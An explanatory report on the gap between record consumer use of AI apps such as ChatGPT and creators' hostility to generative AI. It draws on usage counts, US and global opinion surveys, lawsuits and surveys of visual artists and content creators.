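# Why many creators reject generative AI while consumers use AI apps in record numbers

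## The two reactions and why they seem to conflict

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video after training on large collections of existing work. Most people encounter it through a chatbot app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers typed or spoken requests and can often make pictures. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly active users, meaning people who used it at least once in a given week. By November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, was putting the figure at 1.2 billion, according to *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026).

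Many creators (people who make art, writing, music, games or film) want nothing to do with generative AI. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists, and 99% of those who answered disliked generative AI. But *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) asked 459 self-described artists a milder question, and 45% agreed that AI art models were a positive development for their field.

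Still, the contrast needs explaining, because a product that a billion people use every week would normally be considered well liked. In June 2026, TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* called generative AI "incredibly popular despite a lot of people claiming to dislike it".

### How the models learn and what they produce

The dispute is hard to understand without knowing what happens to a novel or a drawing when a company trains a model on it. The company first collects very large amounts of training data, mostly from the open web. It then filters out what it considers poor or irrelevant and trains the model on the rest.

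A language model, the kind of program that writes ChatGPT's answers, is essentially a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Training software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives the model the start of a passage, and has it assign a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the passage starts "the violinist tightened her" and the next word in the original is "bow". If the model gave "bow" a probability p of 0.02, the software scores the error as −ln p, or about 3.9. With a probability of 0.5, the error would be only about 0.7. The software then shifts the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens. "Learning" here means only this repetition, without anyone typing in the rules of grammar or the plot of *Hamlet*.

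To write something new, the program uses the same calculation without the correction. It takes the user's request, calculates the probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Companies also train the model further, with people or other models grading its answers, and this turns a program that only continues text into one that responds to questions.

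Most image generators released in 2022 use a method called diffusion. Each training example is a picture with the words that accompanied it online. The software mixes random noise into the picture, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that hardly anything remains, and the model estimates from the noisy picture and the caption which part is noise. The software then compares the estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the error. To make a picture, the program starts with pure noise and a typed request, removes some of what the model estimates to be noise, and repeats this step, often dozens of times, until an image is left.

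Image captions on the web often include the artist's name, so training links the name to a style. A user who types the name may then get a picture in that style. The technology had seemed abstract to many illustrators until this made it personal.

Music generators use versions of both methods. Some compress recordings into a sequence of codes and predict the next code, as a language model predicts the next word. Others start with noise and clean it up into sound. Lyrics and genre descriptions serve the same purpose as captions for pictures.

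The finished model consists of numbers shaped by other people's files, not the files themselves, and its output is usually new. Lovato and colleagues include this in their definition of generative AI, which says that the output, taken as a whole, was not in the training data. The qualifier "as a whole" matters because a model can also reproduce some training works almost intact, especially those that occurred many times in the data. An artist who suspects that a company used a particular drawing can seldom check because, as Lovato and colleagues note, companies often keep their training data secret.

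In 2022, people used separate products to generate images and text. Chatbot companies have since combined the two. In late 2023, ChatGPT began making pictures by the simpler method, in which the language model writes a description and passes it to a separate image generator. In March 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a design that treats pieces of a picture as tokens, so that one system handles words and images together. Either way, the user sees one text box, so somebody who opened the app to ask about a tax form can have a watercolour birthday card a minute later without ever having decided to use an image generator.

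It is hard to know how much of this happens. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview with Fry, reports 1.5 billion images a week. If the figure is right, that is little more than one image per weekly user, and the average doesn't show how many users make none.

### From the first image generators to late 2026

Image generators reached the public before ChatGPT did. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, Midjourney opened its generator to the public in July, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as a free download in August. Artists soon found that the programs could imitate their styles when given their names. In December, members of the portfolio site ArtStation filled its pages with "no AI" signs to protest the site's hosting of AI-made pictures alongside their own.

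ChatGPT had come out a few weeks earlier, on 30 November, as what OpenAI called a free research preview. It had 100 million users within two months, according to TechSpot. It produced only text at that point, so artists' initial anger was directed at something other than the app that was breaking records, although the news covered both at the same time and called both AI.

A group of artists took the protest to court in January 2023, when they filed the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. The defendants are now Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. That same year, Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months, with limits on AI among their demands, and novelists and news publishers sued OpenAI over the use of their text.

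Music came next. By the spring of 2024, Suno and Udio could turn a one-line description into a full song with vocals, and in June the major record companies sued both services.

In March 2025, the same pictures drew both enthusiasm and disgust within a week. OpenAI had added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users flooded social media with family photographs redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. Fortune (2025) reported a million sign-ups in a single hour. Miyazaki is well known for disdaining such work, and his phrase "insult to life itself", from a 2016 documentary, again circulated worldwide. He was reacting to an early demonstration of computer-animated movement, years before the present generators. A later Fortune article (2025) reported that the episode revived accusations that AI companies were taking artists' work. OpenAI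 said it had added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist, but users could still imitate the studio's style. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested sharing revenue with artists who opted in.

Video had more setbacks. OpenAI showed its first Sora model in February 2024 and launched a successor with its own app on 30 September 2025, but the product closed on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* attributes the closure to the company cutting side projects that used a lot of server capacity, so it does not seem to be a win for the objectors. Google and xAI carried on with video.

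In late 2026, lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft are at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge may decide some or all of a case without a trial. Much depends on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. AI companies have taken both sides. According to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026), an item on a site that tracks AI copyright disputes, Midjourney and Runway backed OpenAI in October, while some AI startups joined law professors in supporting the authors and publishers.

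The visual artists have longer to wait. Judge William Orrick has set the hearing on class certification and summary judgment in their case for 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after they filed, and there is no trial date (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026). Disney, Universal and Warner Bros are also suing Midjourney, which has responded by demanding that the studios disclose their own internal use of AI (Grant, *Midjourney strikes back*, 2026). Whatever the studios have to disclose, there is no contradiction in a company suing one AI firm and buying from another.

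Among large distributors, a music service has gone furthest. The streaming service Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks starting 9 December 2026, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely*, reports that it expects to delete 29 million of them. Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, calls Tidal the first major streamer to take this step and adds that AI had passed 43% of uploads. That share reflects how easy songs have become to make, not how much people listen to them. A Tidal executive said that 96% of AI songs on the service get no plays, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*. Critics use the word "slop" for material that people turn out in bulk with little care.

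In late November, the same aggregator listed nine music copyright cases against Suno in three American courts. It also carried news of a pledge by 7,000 artists, including Kate Bush and Grace Jones, urging Australia not to weaken its copyright rules for AI companies.

### Three ways the conflict could dissolve

Mass use and fierce rejection contradict each other only if the same people are responsible for both, they are reacting to the same thing, and using a product means approving of it.

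Perhaps the users and the objectors are different people. Professional illustrators, novelists and composers are a small part of any population, so ChatGPT's weekly user count would barely change if they all stopped using it. For this to be the main explanation, creators would have to use chatbots much less than other people, and the general public would have to be fairly content with AI. The second condition is already in doubt, because TechSpot noted in its report on the billion-user record that opinion of AI was getting worse as use grew.

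Alternatively, the two groups may have different products in mind. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and someone who finds a generated picture on a book cover will both say "AI", but they may agree about each use once they notice they are discussing different things. A few of the artists whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed used a chatbot for side tasks such as marketing keywords, though most avoided both text and image tools. If this explanation is right, hostility should fall sharply when people are asked about transcription or bookkeeping and rise when they are asked about finished art.

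Using AI may also not mean approving of it. A count of weekly users includes people who are delighted with an app, people whose employers insist on it, and people who wish it did not exist but use it because it is free and quick. In a town with ten freelance copywriters, for example, one might start drafting with AI and halve the price. The other nine might then follow to keep their clients, even if most of the ten would have voted to leave things as they were. This is a collective trap, in which each person gains by using a product that many of them would prefer nobody used. People can also have mixed feelings without being in such a trap. In the survey by Lovato and colleagues, 22% of the artists agreed both that AI models threaten art workers and that they are a positive development in art.

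These explanations could all be true at once, to different degrees in different trades. They would explain how hostility and heavy use can exist together, but not why creators are hostile. That hostility has five main possible explanations.

1. Lost work: clients and audiences may accept AI output in place of work for which they would have paid a person, which is known as substitution.
2. Training without permission: creators may object that companies built the models out of their work without asking or paying, whether or not they have lost any income.
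3. The label effect: people may rate a work lower once they hear that AI made it, with the work itself unchanged, and creators may share that reaction.
4. What the word "AI" calls to mind: creators may think first of machines that make pictures, prose and songs, where other people think of a search tool or help with homework.
5. Social pressure: some creators who are indifferent or curious in private may condemn AI in public because their peers and clients punish its use.

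## How many people use AI apps, for what, and whether use means approval

A claim that an app "has a billion users" can refer to downloads, monthly users or weekly users. Download totals include every installation, even if the person deletes the app an hour later. A monthly active user opened the app at least once in a given month, and a weekly active user opened it at least once in a given week. Suppose 1,000 people install a picture app in October, 300 of them open it in November, and 100 open it in the last week of November. The app then has 1,000 downloads, 300 monthly users and 100 weekly users, and its maker could truthfully advertise any of these numbers. None of these numbers measures whether people liked the app. Retention, the share of new users who still use the app after a set time, is a better indication, but companies seldom publish it.

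### ChatGPT's billion users

The record that TechSpot reported in June 2026 was a monthly count. Sensor Tower, a market intelligence firm, estimated that one billion people had used ChatGPT's mobile app in a month, about three and a half years after its launch. Google Maps, the previous record holder, took around five years. OpenAI's own headline figure counts weekly users, including people who use ChatGPT in a web browser. It was about 400 million in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), and 900 million a year later, according to CTV News. By November 2026 it was 1.2 billion, and Schwartz quotes Fry as saying that the last 200 million had arrived in two months. OpenAI had hoped to reach its first billion by the end of 2025 but missed that target.

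OpenAI's count of weekly users may include the same person more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and university researchers, which explains how the company counted at the time. It counted people who logged in once per account and everyone else once per browser cookie, a small file that a website leaves on a device. Somebody with a work account, a private account and a tablet on which they never log in could therefore count as three weekly users. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and there is no reliable public estimate of how many separate people the 1.2 billion includes. But the error would have to be very large to matter here, since 800 million people would remain even if a third of the total were duplicates.

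Surveys avoid this problem by counting people. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 whether they ever use a chatbot, and 49% said yes. The share who used ChatGPT was 44%, up from 34% a year earlier and 18% in the summer of 2023, although the question's wording changed slightly between surveys. About a quarter of all adults used a chatbot every day.

The same survey shows that half of American adults don't use chatbots. Two-thirds of these non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Sixty per cent gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using them, 54% gave worries about their personal information, and 45% gave distrust of the answers. Only 3% gave fear of being judged by others, so social pressure isn't what keeps the general public away, even if it exists among creators.

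### Apps that only generate video or music

ChatGPT has many uses, so its user count cannot show how much people want AI-made pictures, films or songs. The use of an app that only makes such media is better evidence, and OpenAI's video app Sora is the best-documented example.

Sora let people make short videos, put themselves into them and share them in a social feed. It reached one million downloads in five days, according to Sherwood News, although it then ran only on iPhones and required an invitation. That was faster than ChatGPT. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that downloads then fell 32% in December 2025 and another 45% in January, to 1.2 million, as reported in Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*. That works out to about 3.2 million downloads in November and 2.2 million in December.

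Sora lost existing users as well as new downloads, which the fall in downloads alone would not show. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites the Wall Street Journal for a peak of about one million users, which soon dropped to around 500,000 and never recovered. At the headline's million dollars a day, Sora was then costing OpenAI about $2 a day per user. Sensor Tower's estimate for March 2026 was much higher, 4.7 million monthly users, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). Both figures could be right if the Journal was counting daily users, but The Decoder does not give the period.

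Even while OpenAI's Sora app was popular, its downloads were a poor guide to approval. BGR's *OpenAI's Sora App Is A Massive Hit* reported that the app had an average rating of 2.8 stars when it had more than a million downloads. Ratings are a rough measure too, since annoyed people have more reason to leave one. Still, so many downloads with such a low rating show that many people will try an app out of curiosity.

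When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, it also gave up a deal under which Disney would have invested $1 billion and licensed more than 200 characters. No money had changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI closed Sora to save computing power, but it would probably have been more reluctant to do so if the app's audience had still been growing.

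Sora's rivals have outlasted it. Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, had 7.8 million monthly users in March 2026 and 2.6 million weekly users in the last full week of that month. Only about a third of Kling's monthly users therefore use it in a particular week, which is typical of a tool that people use as needed. Kling's monthly total was less than 1% of Sensor Tower's estimate for ChatGPT's app in June 2026.

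In music, Suno said in November 2025 that nearly 100 million people had made songs with it. That total goes back to the service's start and includes people who made one song and never returned. A few months later, the company reported two million paying subscribers, about 2% of that total. Suno is still running, and two million subscribers is a real business. Paying every month is better evidence of approval than downloading an app.

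Generation seems to draw far more people as one feature of a chatbot than as a destination of its own.

### What people do with ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers used software to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic, and three topics made up nearly 80% of the total.

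- Practical guidance, at around 29%, covers advice fitted to the person asking, such as a workout plan or help with schoolwork.
- Seeking information, which grew from 14% to 24% within a year, covers what people would otherwise type into a search engine.
- Writing, which fell from 36% to about 24% over the same year, covers emails, reports and other text.

In about two-thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text they supply, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that requests for fiction make up only 1.4% of messages, and requests to create an image 4.2%.

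These shares give a good picture of the typical user but obscure the scale of production. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so 1.4% is about 35 million daily messages about fiction, and 4.2% is about 105 million daily requests for an image. Someone who sells illustrations has more reason to care about the number of image requests than about their share of all messages.

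*From asking to doing* (2026), part of OpenAI's regular Signals updates, puts multimedia at 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026, still well behind guidance, writing and information. OpenAI calls it the fastest-growing use and links the rise to a new image generator released in April. The category covers analysing and finding media as well as creating images, so a request to explain a photograph can count too. In the 2025 study, image creation made up 4.2 of the category's 6.0 percentage points. If that proportion still held in 2026, image creation would be about 5.5% of messages.

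The growth also looks less dramatic over a longer period. Chatterji and colleagues found that multimedia had already risen from about 2% to just over 7% of messages in the year to July 2025, with a spike around the Studio Ghibli craze. If the two series are comparable, the share barely changed in the following year, and the number of pictures grew mainly because overall use of ChatGPT grew.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the Signals series to September 2026, covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes accounts that companies run for their staff, as well as Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The data therefore omit an advertising agency that makes storyboards on a company account, which is the kind of commercial use many illustrators fear most. The Signals shares describe what people do with ChatGPT on their own accounts well, but they are weak evidence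 of how businesses use it.

Fry's figure of 1.5 billion images a week, which the research firm Sacra also reports, averages 1.25 per weekly user. The average among users who made images would be 12.5 if one user in ten made them, or 2.5 if half did.

The February survey of US adults suggests that a large share of chatbot users make pictures at least occasionally, a use that worries creators. Among chatbot users, 48% said they use chatbots to create or edit images or videos, which comes to 24% of all adults. Searching for information was far more common, at 86% of users. Chatbots are also what Americans most often think of first when they hear "AI".

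Images can account for only 7.8% of messages even if 48% of users make them, and this would be true even if one figure were not American and the other global. Suppose ten people each send 50 messages in a month, and five of them ask for eight pictures each while the other five ask for none. Half of the group makes pictures, but pictures account for 40 of 500 messages, or 8%. Most people who generate images seem to do so occasionally, among everyday requests such as recipes and tax questions.

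The survey's wording also includes editing, so the 48% includes people who remove a stranger from a holiday photograph as well as people who generate a fantasy landscape. Neither the survey nor the message data measures how much of this use replaces work that an artist would have sold.

### Whether users like what they use

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose. By that standard ChatGPT does well, because most of its users are free to stop but keep using it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a small random sample of new accounts and found that, six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had doubled the number of kinds of task they had tried. This is quite unlike what happened with Sora, and it is hard to explain if people find ChatGPT worthless.

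Most chatbot users in the February survey found chatbots useful. Among users, 61% said chatbots help their productivity, and 9% said chatbots hurt it. The split was 58% to 10% for how well informed they are. Fewer users reported help with creativity (43%), and more reported harm (22%). Most saw no effect on their happiness, and slightly more said chatbots hurt their relationships than said chatbots helped.

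Users enjoyed chatbots less than the usage records might suggest. 36% enjoyed them a great deal or a fair amount, 38% enjoyed them somewhat, and 25% enjoyed them not too much or not at all. That last group is the most direct evidence that people can use chatbots without liking them, because the same people answered both questions.

Respondents were much gloomier about AI as a whole. Over the next 20 years, 16% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 40% expected a negative one. When asked about the effect on themselves, 23% expected it to be positive and 31% negative. Sixty-three per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure.

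The February answers, broken down by group in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), give mixed evidence on whether use and approval go together. The groups that use chatbots most are only sometimes the most hopeful.

| Group of US adults | Use a chatbot | Society: positive / negative | Themselves: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 16% / 40% | 23% / 31% |
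| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 14% / 48% | 20% / 37% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 15% / 35% | 17% / 28% |
| Men | 50% | 22% / 36% | 29% / 27% |
| Women | 47% | 11% / 43% | 17% / 33% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% / 40% | 17% / 32% |
| Upper income | 66% | 23% / 33% | 34% / 24% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 70% | 30% / 24% | 41% / 20% |

High chatbot use in a group is a poor guide to what that group thinks of AI. Asian Americans and richer Americans use chatbots more and also expect more good from AI. But young adults, who use chatbots at the same rate as the richest group, have the most negative view of AI of any age group. Men and women are almost equally likely to use chatbots, yet men are twice as likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on society.

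Among adults under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect AI to harm society. Those shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% must do both, and the real overlap is probably larger. It is not unusual, then, for people in this age group to use AI and expect harm from it. They are also closely divided on creativity, with 25% of all adults under 30 saying that chatbots help theirs and 20% saying that chatbots hurt it. Older age groups lean more clearly towards "help".

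Concern about AI in daily life is also high. In a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share had risen from 37% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to 52% by August 2023, when fewer than one adult in five had tried ChatGPT. Use has more than doubled since then, and the concerned share in 2026 was again 52%. This timing gives little support to the idea that Americans like AI less the more they use it, but wider use has not reduced concern on this question either.

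These answers can be consistent. A person can find a chatbot handy for planning meals and still expect AI to eliminate jobs, fill the web with fakes or give a few companies too much power. The questions about enjoyment and productivity concern a product the respondent uses now, while those about society concern a whole technology over two decades, most of which the respondent doesn't control.

Disapproval sometimes changes what people do. On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, people deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by TechSpot. But many of the angry users seem to have switched to another chatbot, since the episode pushed Anthropic's Claude to the top of the iPhone's list of free apps. ChatGPT had passed a billion users by the end of July. A boycott is much easier when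 a close substitute is available, and this one moved users between AI companies without reducing the use of AI.

### Use that people did not choose

Some people use AI because it appeared in something they already used. In the February survey, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% used a chatbot, so at least 11% read AI-written answers without using a chatbot. People can read these summaries without having chosen to use AI, and avoiding them takes some effort. In May 2026, Google redesigned its search box to take longer questions, pictures and videos. An analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* said the aim was to persuade people that they can get AI answers without leaving Google.

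People may also have little choice about using AI at work. Thirty-eight per cent of employed adults in the survey use chatbots in their jobs. Some found the tool on their own and love it, while others have a manager who tracks whether they use it, but the survey had no question to distinguish the two groups. Some professional artists report similar pressure from employers and clients.

Because some AI use is imposed, a general claim that "most people use AI" is weak evidence of approval. ChatGPT's weekly user count is better evidence. It excludes people who only see Google's AI summaries, and Chatterji and colleagues found that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages on consumer accounts were unrelated to work. People who ask ChatGPT about a rash or a recipe in the evening are mostly using it by choice.

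### Whether AI is a collective trap

People may freely choose a product, and keep choosing it, yet wish it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The students answered questions about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake so that exaggerating could cost them money.

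The researchers asked users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else kept theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But when the shutdown would also include the other students at their university, the average user was willing to pay for it to happen, $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. A standard economic analysis would use only the first set of answers and conclude that users value the apps.

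Users of an ordinary good product would need to be paid to give it up, whether they quit alone or along with everyone else. In a collective trap, users would need to be paid to quit alone but would pay to have everyone quit, themselves included. Students needed $59 to quit TikTok alone but would pay $28 to have everyone on campus quit, so other students' use of the app accounted for an $87 difference.

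Students without an account are the closest parallel to artists who refuse to use AI. They would have paid an average of $67 to get other students off TikTok and $39 to get them off Instagram. A product can harm people who don't use it, and user counts leave those people out.

Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on generative AI, though it would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask freelance illustrators or copywriters how much money they would need to give up AI tools for a month while their competitors kept them, and then how much they would need, or would pay, if all their competitors gave them up too. Until someone does this, the idea that AI is a collective trap is a guess, though a reasonable one for some trades.

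The survey answers above cannot replace such an experiment. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast while half of them use chatbots, which is consistent with a trap but also with ordinary annoyance at other people's behaviour. Drivers complain about traffic, yet most would refuse a world without cars. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether users would give up their own access if everyone else did too, and the surveys did not include that question.

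A trap seems likely in some uses of AI and not in others. The students seem to have feared missing out on what their friends were doing. Hardly anybody misses out socially by not asking a chatbot for a lasagne recipe, and the lack of interest among American non-users suggests that most of them lose little by staying away. The pressure to use AI should be stronger where people compete and AI makes one of them faster or cheaper. Freelance copywriters who have to match a rival's halved price are in that position, and so are students whose classmates hand in polished essays. Since most messages on consumer accounts are unrelated to work, competition between workers could explain only a minority of ChatGPT's use. It could explain a much larger part of creators' use of AI, because creators compete to sell their work.

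### Differences between regions

Most of the opinion data so far come from the United States, but most ChatGPT users live elsewhere. If 44% of roughly 270 million American adults use ChatGPT, that is about 120 million people. Even if all of them use it every week, they make up only a tenth of the weekly total. OpenAI reports that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, and that relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia.

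Attitudes differ in a similar way. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos interviews people online, and its respondents in several poorer countries are more urban and better educated than the population, so the survey may overstate the excitement there. But OpenAI's data on ChatGPT messages are consistent with the survey, as more than 10% of messages in Brazil and Colombia concern multimedia, compared with 7.8% worldwide.

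Some of the apparent conflict between use and opinion comes from comparing different populations. A headline that contrasts a billion users with worried Americans combines a global count with opinion in one of the more nervous regions. A Brazilian student who makes pictures with ChatGPT and is excited about AI would be included in that count but doesn't share the Americans' worry. The difference in populations doesn't explain all of the conflict, though, because half of American adults use chatbots too, and the youngest adults are among both the heaviest users and the most pessimistic.

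## What creators say, and how the choice of respondents changes the answer

In one recent survey, 85% of professional visual artists said they never use generative AI at work. In another, 75% of online creators who had tried AI called it integrated or essential to their work. Both results can be right, because "creator" can mean a comic artist or someone who films product reviews, and "using AI" can mean removing hiss from a recording or generating an entire film.

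### The 378 visual artists

The most hostile answers come from the survey by Jiang and colleagues, who recruited between October 2025 and January 2026. They accepted anyone who identified as a professional visual artist or had earned any money from visual art, which let in graphic designers, videographers and tattoo artists as well as illustrators. Thirty-five people joined through flyers at an artists' convention or through artists whom Jiang trusted to pass the survey on. The other 343 came from online communities on sites such as Bluesky, Tumblr and Instagram, and had to send evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio, before receiving a personal link. None of the respondents were paid for answering, and three-quarters said they made their living mainly from their art.

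The portfolio check keeps out bots and people who feel strongly about AI but have never sold a drawing. It doesn't show whether the artists who answered are typical.

Ninety-nine per cent of respondents disliked generative AI, and 92% disliked it strongly. Eighty-eight per cent never used image generators, and 85% never used generative AI of any kind at work. Some had tried the early programs and stopped because the results were unusable or because they learned where the training data came from. Those who did use AI often described pressure from an employer or client, so the 15% who used it at work were not all willing users. Even so, 45% came across AI images every day in their work, and some clients sent a generated picture as the starting point for a commission.

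Eighty per cent believed they were competing with generative AI. Large majorities said it had reduced their opportunities to earn (90%), made their jobs or client base less secure (75%) and harmed their career growth (77%, against 1% who saw a benefit). A third faced shorter deadlines, and 57% felt they had lost bargaining power. They were less negative about their future careers, with 61% negative and 17% positive. Some of the optimists expected customers to keep valuing human work, and one illustrator said the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers.

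Only 54% reported a negative effect on their income and 43% were neutral, compared with the 90% who saw fewer opportunities to earn. Perhaps many artists notice a drop in enquiries before their earnings fall. But opportunities are harder to count than last year's income, which an artist can look up, so a general dislike of AI may influence the answers about opportunities more.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be skewed. They told artists that the survey was about AI's effects on the workplace, which could have attracted people with a grievance and put off people with no strong view. Invitations also spread through the contacts of Jiang, an illustrator. Nine in ten respondents lived in the United States, Canada or Europe.

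A calculation shows how much self-selection could matter. Suppose artists who dislike AI were r times as likely to take the survey as artists who don't. The true odds of disliking AI are then the odds in the sample divided by r. The sample odds were 99 to 1, so if r is 10, the true odds are 9.9 to 1, and 91% of artists dislike AI. Applying the same correction to the share with a strong dislike lowers it from 92% to about 53%. Even with a great deal of self-selection, then, most artists would still dislike AI, but the survey may overstate how strongly. Nobody knows the value of r, and the 1% who did not dislike AI were only about four people.

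The respondents also differ from the general population in ways that may affect their answers. About two-thirds identified as LGBTQ+, 19% as transgender and 25% as disabled. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) cites an American survey in which women and transgender, non-binary and disabled people had more negative attitudes to AI than others. Views varied more among the 15 queer artists interviewed for the paper than among the 378 survey respondents. Nine disliked generative AI, four were neutral and two liked it. Fifteen interviews are too few to estimate a percentage for queer artists in general, but they don't suggest that identity alone could produce a figure of 99%.

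### Surveys by companies that sell to creators

Adobe makes Photoshop and sells AI tools under the name Firefly, so it gains if its customers believe everybody else already uses AI. The 75% figure comes from Adobe's *87 Percent of Creators Say Creative AI Is Growing Their Business* (2026), which reports a Harris Poll survey of more than 16,000 creators in eight countries, conducted in May 2026. The survey defined creators as people who publish digital content several times a month and earn money from it. Adobe describes them as "social-first" and contrasts them with people who have full-time jobs in traditional creative roles.

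Both the 75% and the 87% in the headline leave out creators who have never tried creative AI. The announcement does not give the size of that group, so readers cannot convert either figure into a share of all creators. If 80 of every 100 creators had tried it, for instance, the 75% would amount to 60 of every 100. Adobe also defines creative AI broadly, including tools that help with ideas and editing as well as generation. Even in this favourable sample, 57% said the output usually needs moderate or extensive editing before they can share it.

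Adobe's other survey, *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026), covers trades closer to those that Jiang and colleagues studied. Its nearly 2,000 respondents in the United States, Britain and Japan include graphic designers, illustrators, photographers and video professionals as well as independent creators. Adobe sorted them into four groups by their use of AI and their attitudes toward it.

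- "AI Champions" (25%) are mostly excited about AI, and nearly half of them use it every day.
- "Enthusiastic Converts" (24%) mostly find AI good for their work, though 68% of them worry about copyright.
- The "Pragmatic Middle" (41%) tend to use AI weekly and have not made up their minds.
- "Deliberate Skeptics" (10%) rarely use AI, and 39% of them are strictly against it in creative work.

The sceptics are a cluster of people who gave similar answers to many questions, and other groups contain doubters too, so the share of creatives who doubt AI is probably higher than 10%. In the Pragmatic Middle, 27% were excited about AI and 51% were mostly open to it, which leaves 22% who were neither. If those people and the few left over among the Converts were all sceptical of AI or against it, doubters make up about 19% of the whole sample. Adobe's figures for American creative professionals are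 similar, with 50% excited and 30% mostly open, which leaves 20%.

Adobe's published numbers are not entirely consistent. The web version, Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI*, says 38% of creatives use AI daily, but daily use in the four groups averages about 30%. The 38% may be an American figure, because daily use among American professionals ranges from 34% to 41% depending on role.

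Adobe found that 25% of American illustrators were sceptical of AI or against it, while Jiang and colleagues found that 99% of visual artists disliked generative AI, in a sample that included many American illustrators. Part of the gap could come from the wording, because an illustrator who likes automatic background removal can be open to "AI" and still detest "generative AI". Adobe also excluded anyone who was not at all familiar with AI, though by 2026 that can't have removed many illustrators. These differences seem too small to explain a gap of 74 percentage points, so most of it probably comes from who took part. Adobe's illustrators answered a software company's questionnaire, while the 378 artists in the other survey heard about it from fellow artists.

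Uppbeat has the opposite commercial interest, because it supplies music and other material for videos and advertises that human artists made all of it. *The Uppbeat Creator Report 2026* is based on a survey of the company's own community in February and March 2026, which received 1,792 responses from weekend hobbyists as well as agencies (Beeson, 2026). The respondents had already chosen a library of human-made work. Even so, 59.4% accepted AI for technical help such as captions and noise removal, and 56.5% accepted it for ideas and research (Uppbeat, 2026). Only 20.2% accepted AI for generating music, sounds or other assets, which competes with Uppbeat's product, and 6.7% accepted fully AI-generated content.

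Epidemic Sound, which also licenses music to people who make videos, got a different picture from its survey of 3,000 professional content creators in Britain and the United States. Net Influencer's *Over 90 percent of creators use AI as licensing gaps persist* reports that 94% of them use AI tools and 30% make fully AI-generated content. The two companies asked different questions, one about what is acceptable and the other about what people do. Some creators may well make things they would not call acceptable, particularly as 89% in Epidemic Sound's survey felt some pressure to adopt AI to stay competitive.

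### Surveys with less commercial interest

DIGIT Lab's *Four in five designers (81%) say AI dulls creativity* (2026) covers 500 creative professionals in Britain. The lab, a publicly funded research centre at the University of Exeter, has no AI product to sell, but it was preparing a book on creativity in the age of AI when it published the results. Ninety-four per cent of respondents used AI in some part of their process and 42% used it daily, but only 11% thought AI output should count as true creativity. At least 83% therefore used AI without considering its output true creativity.

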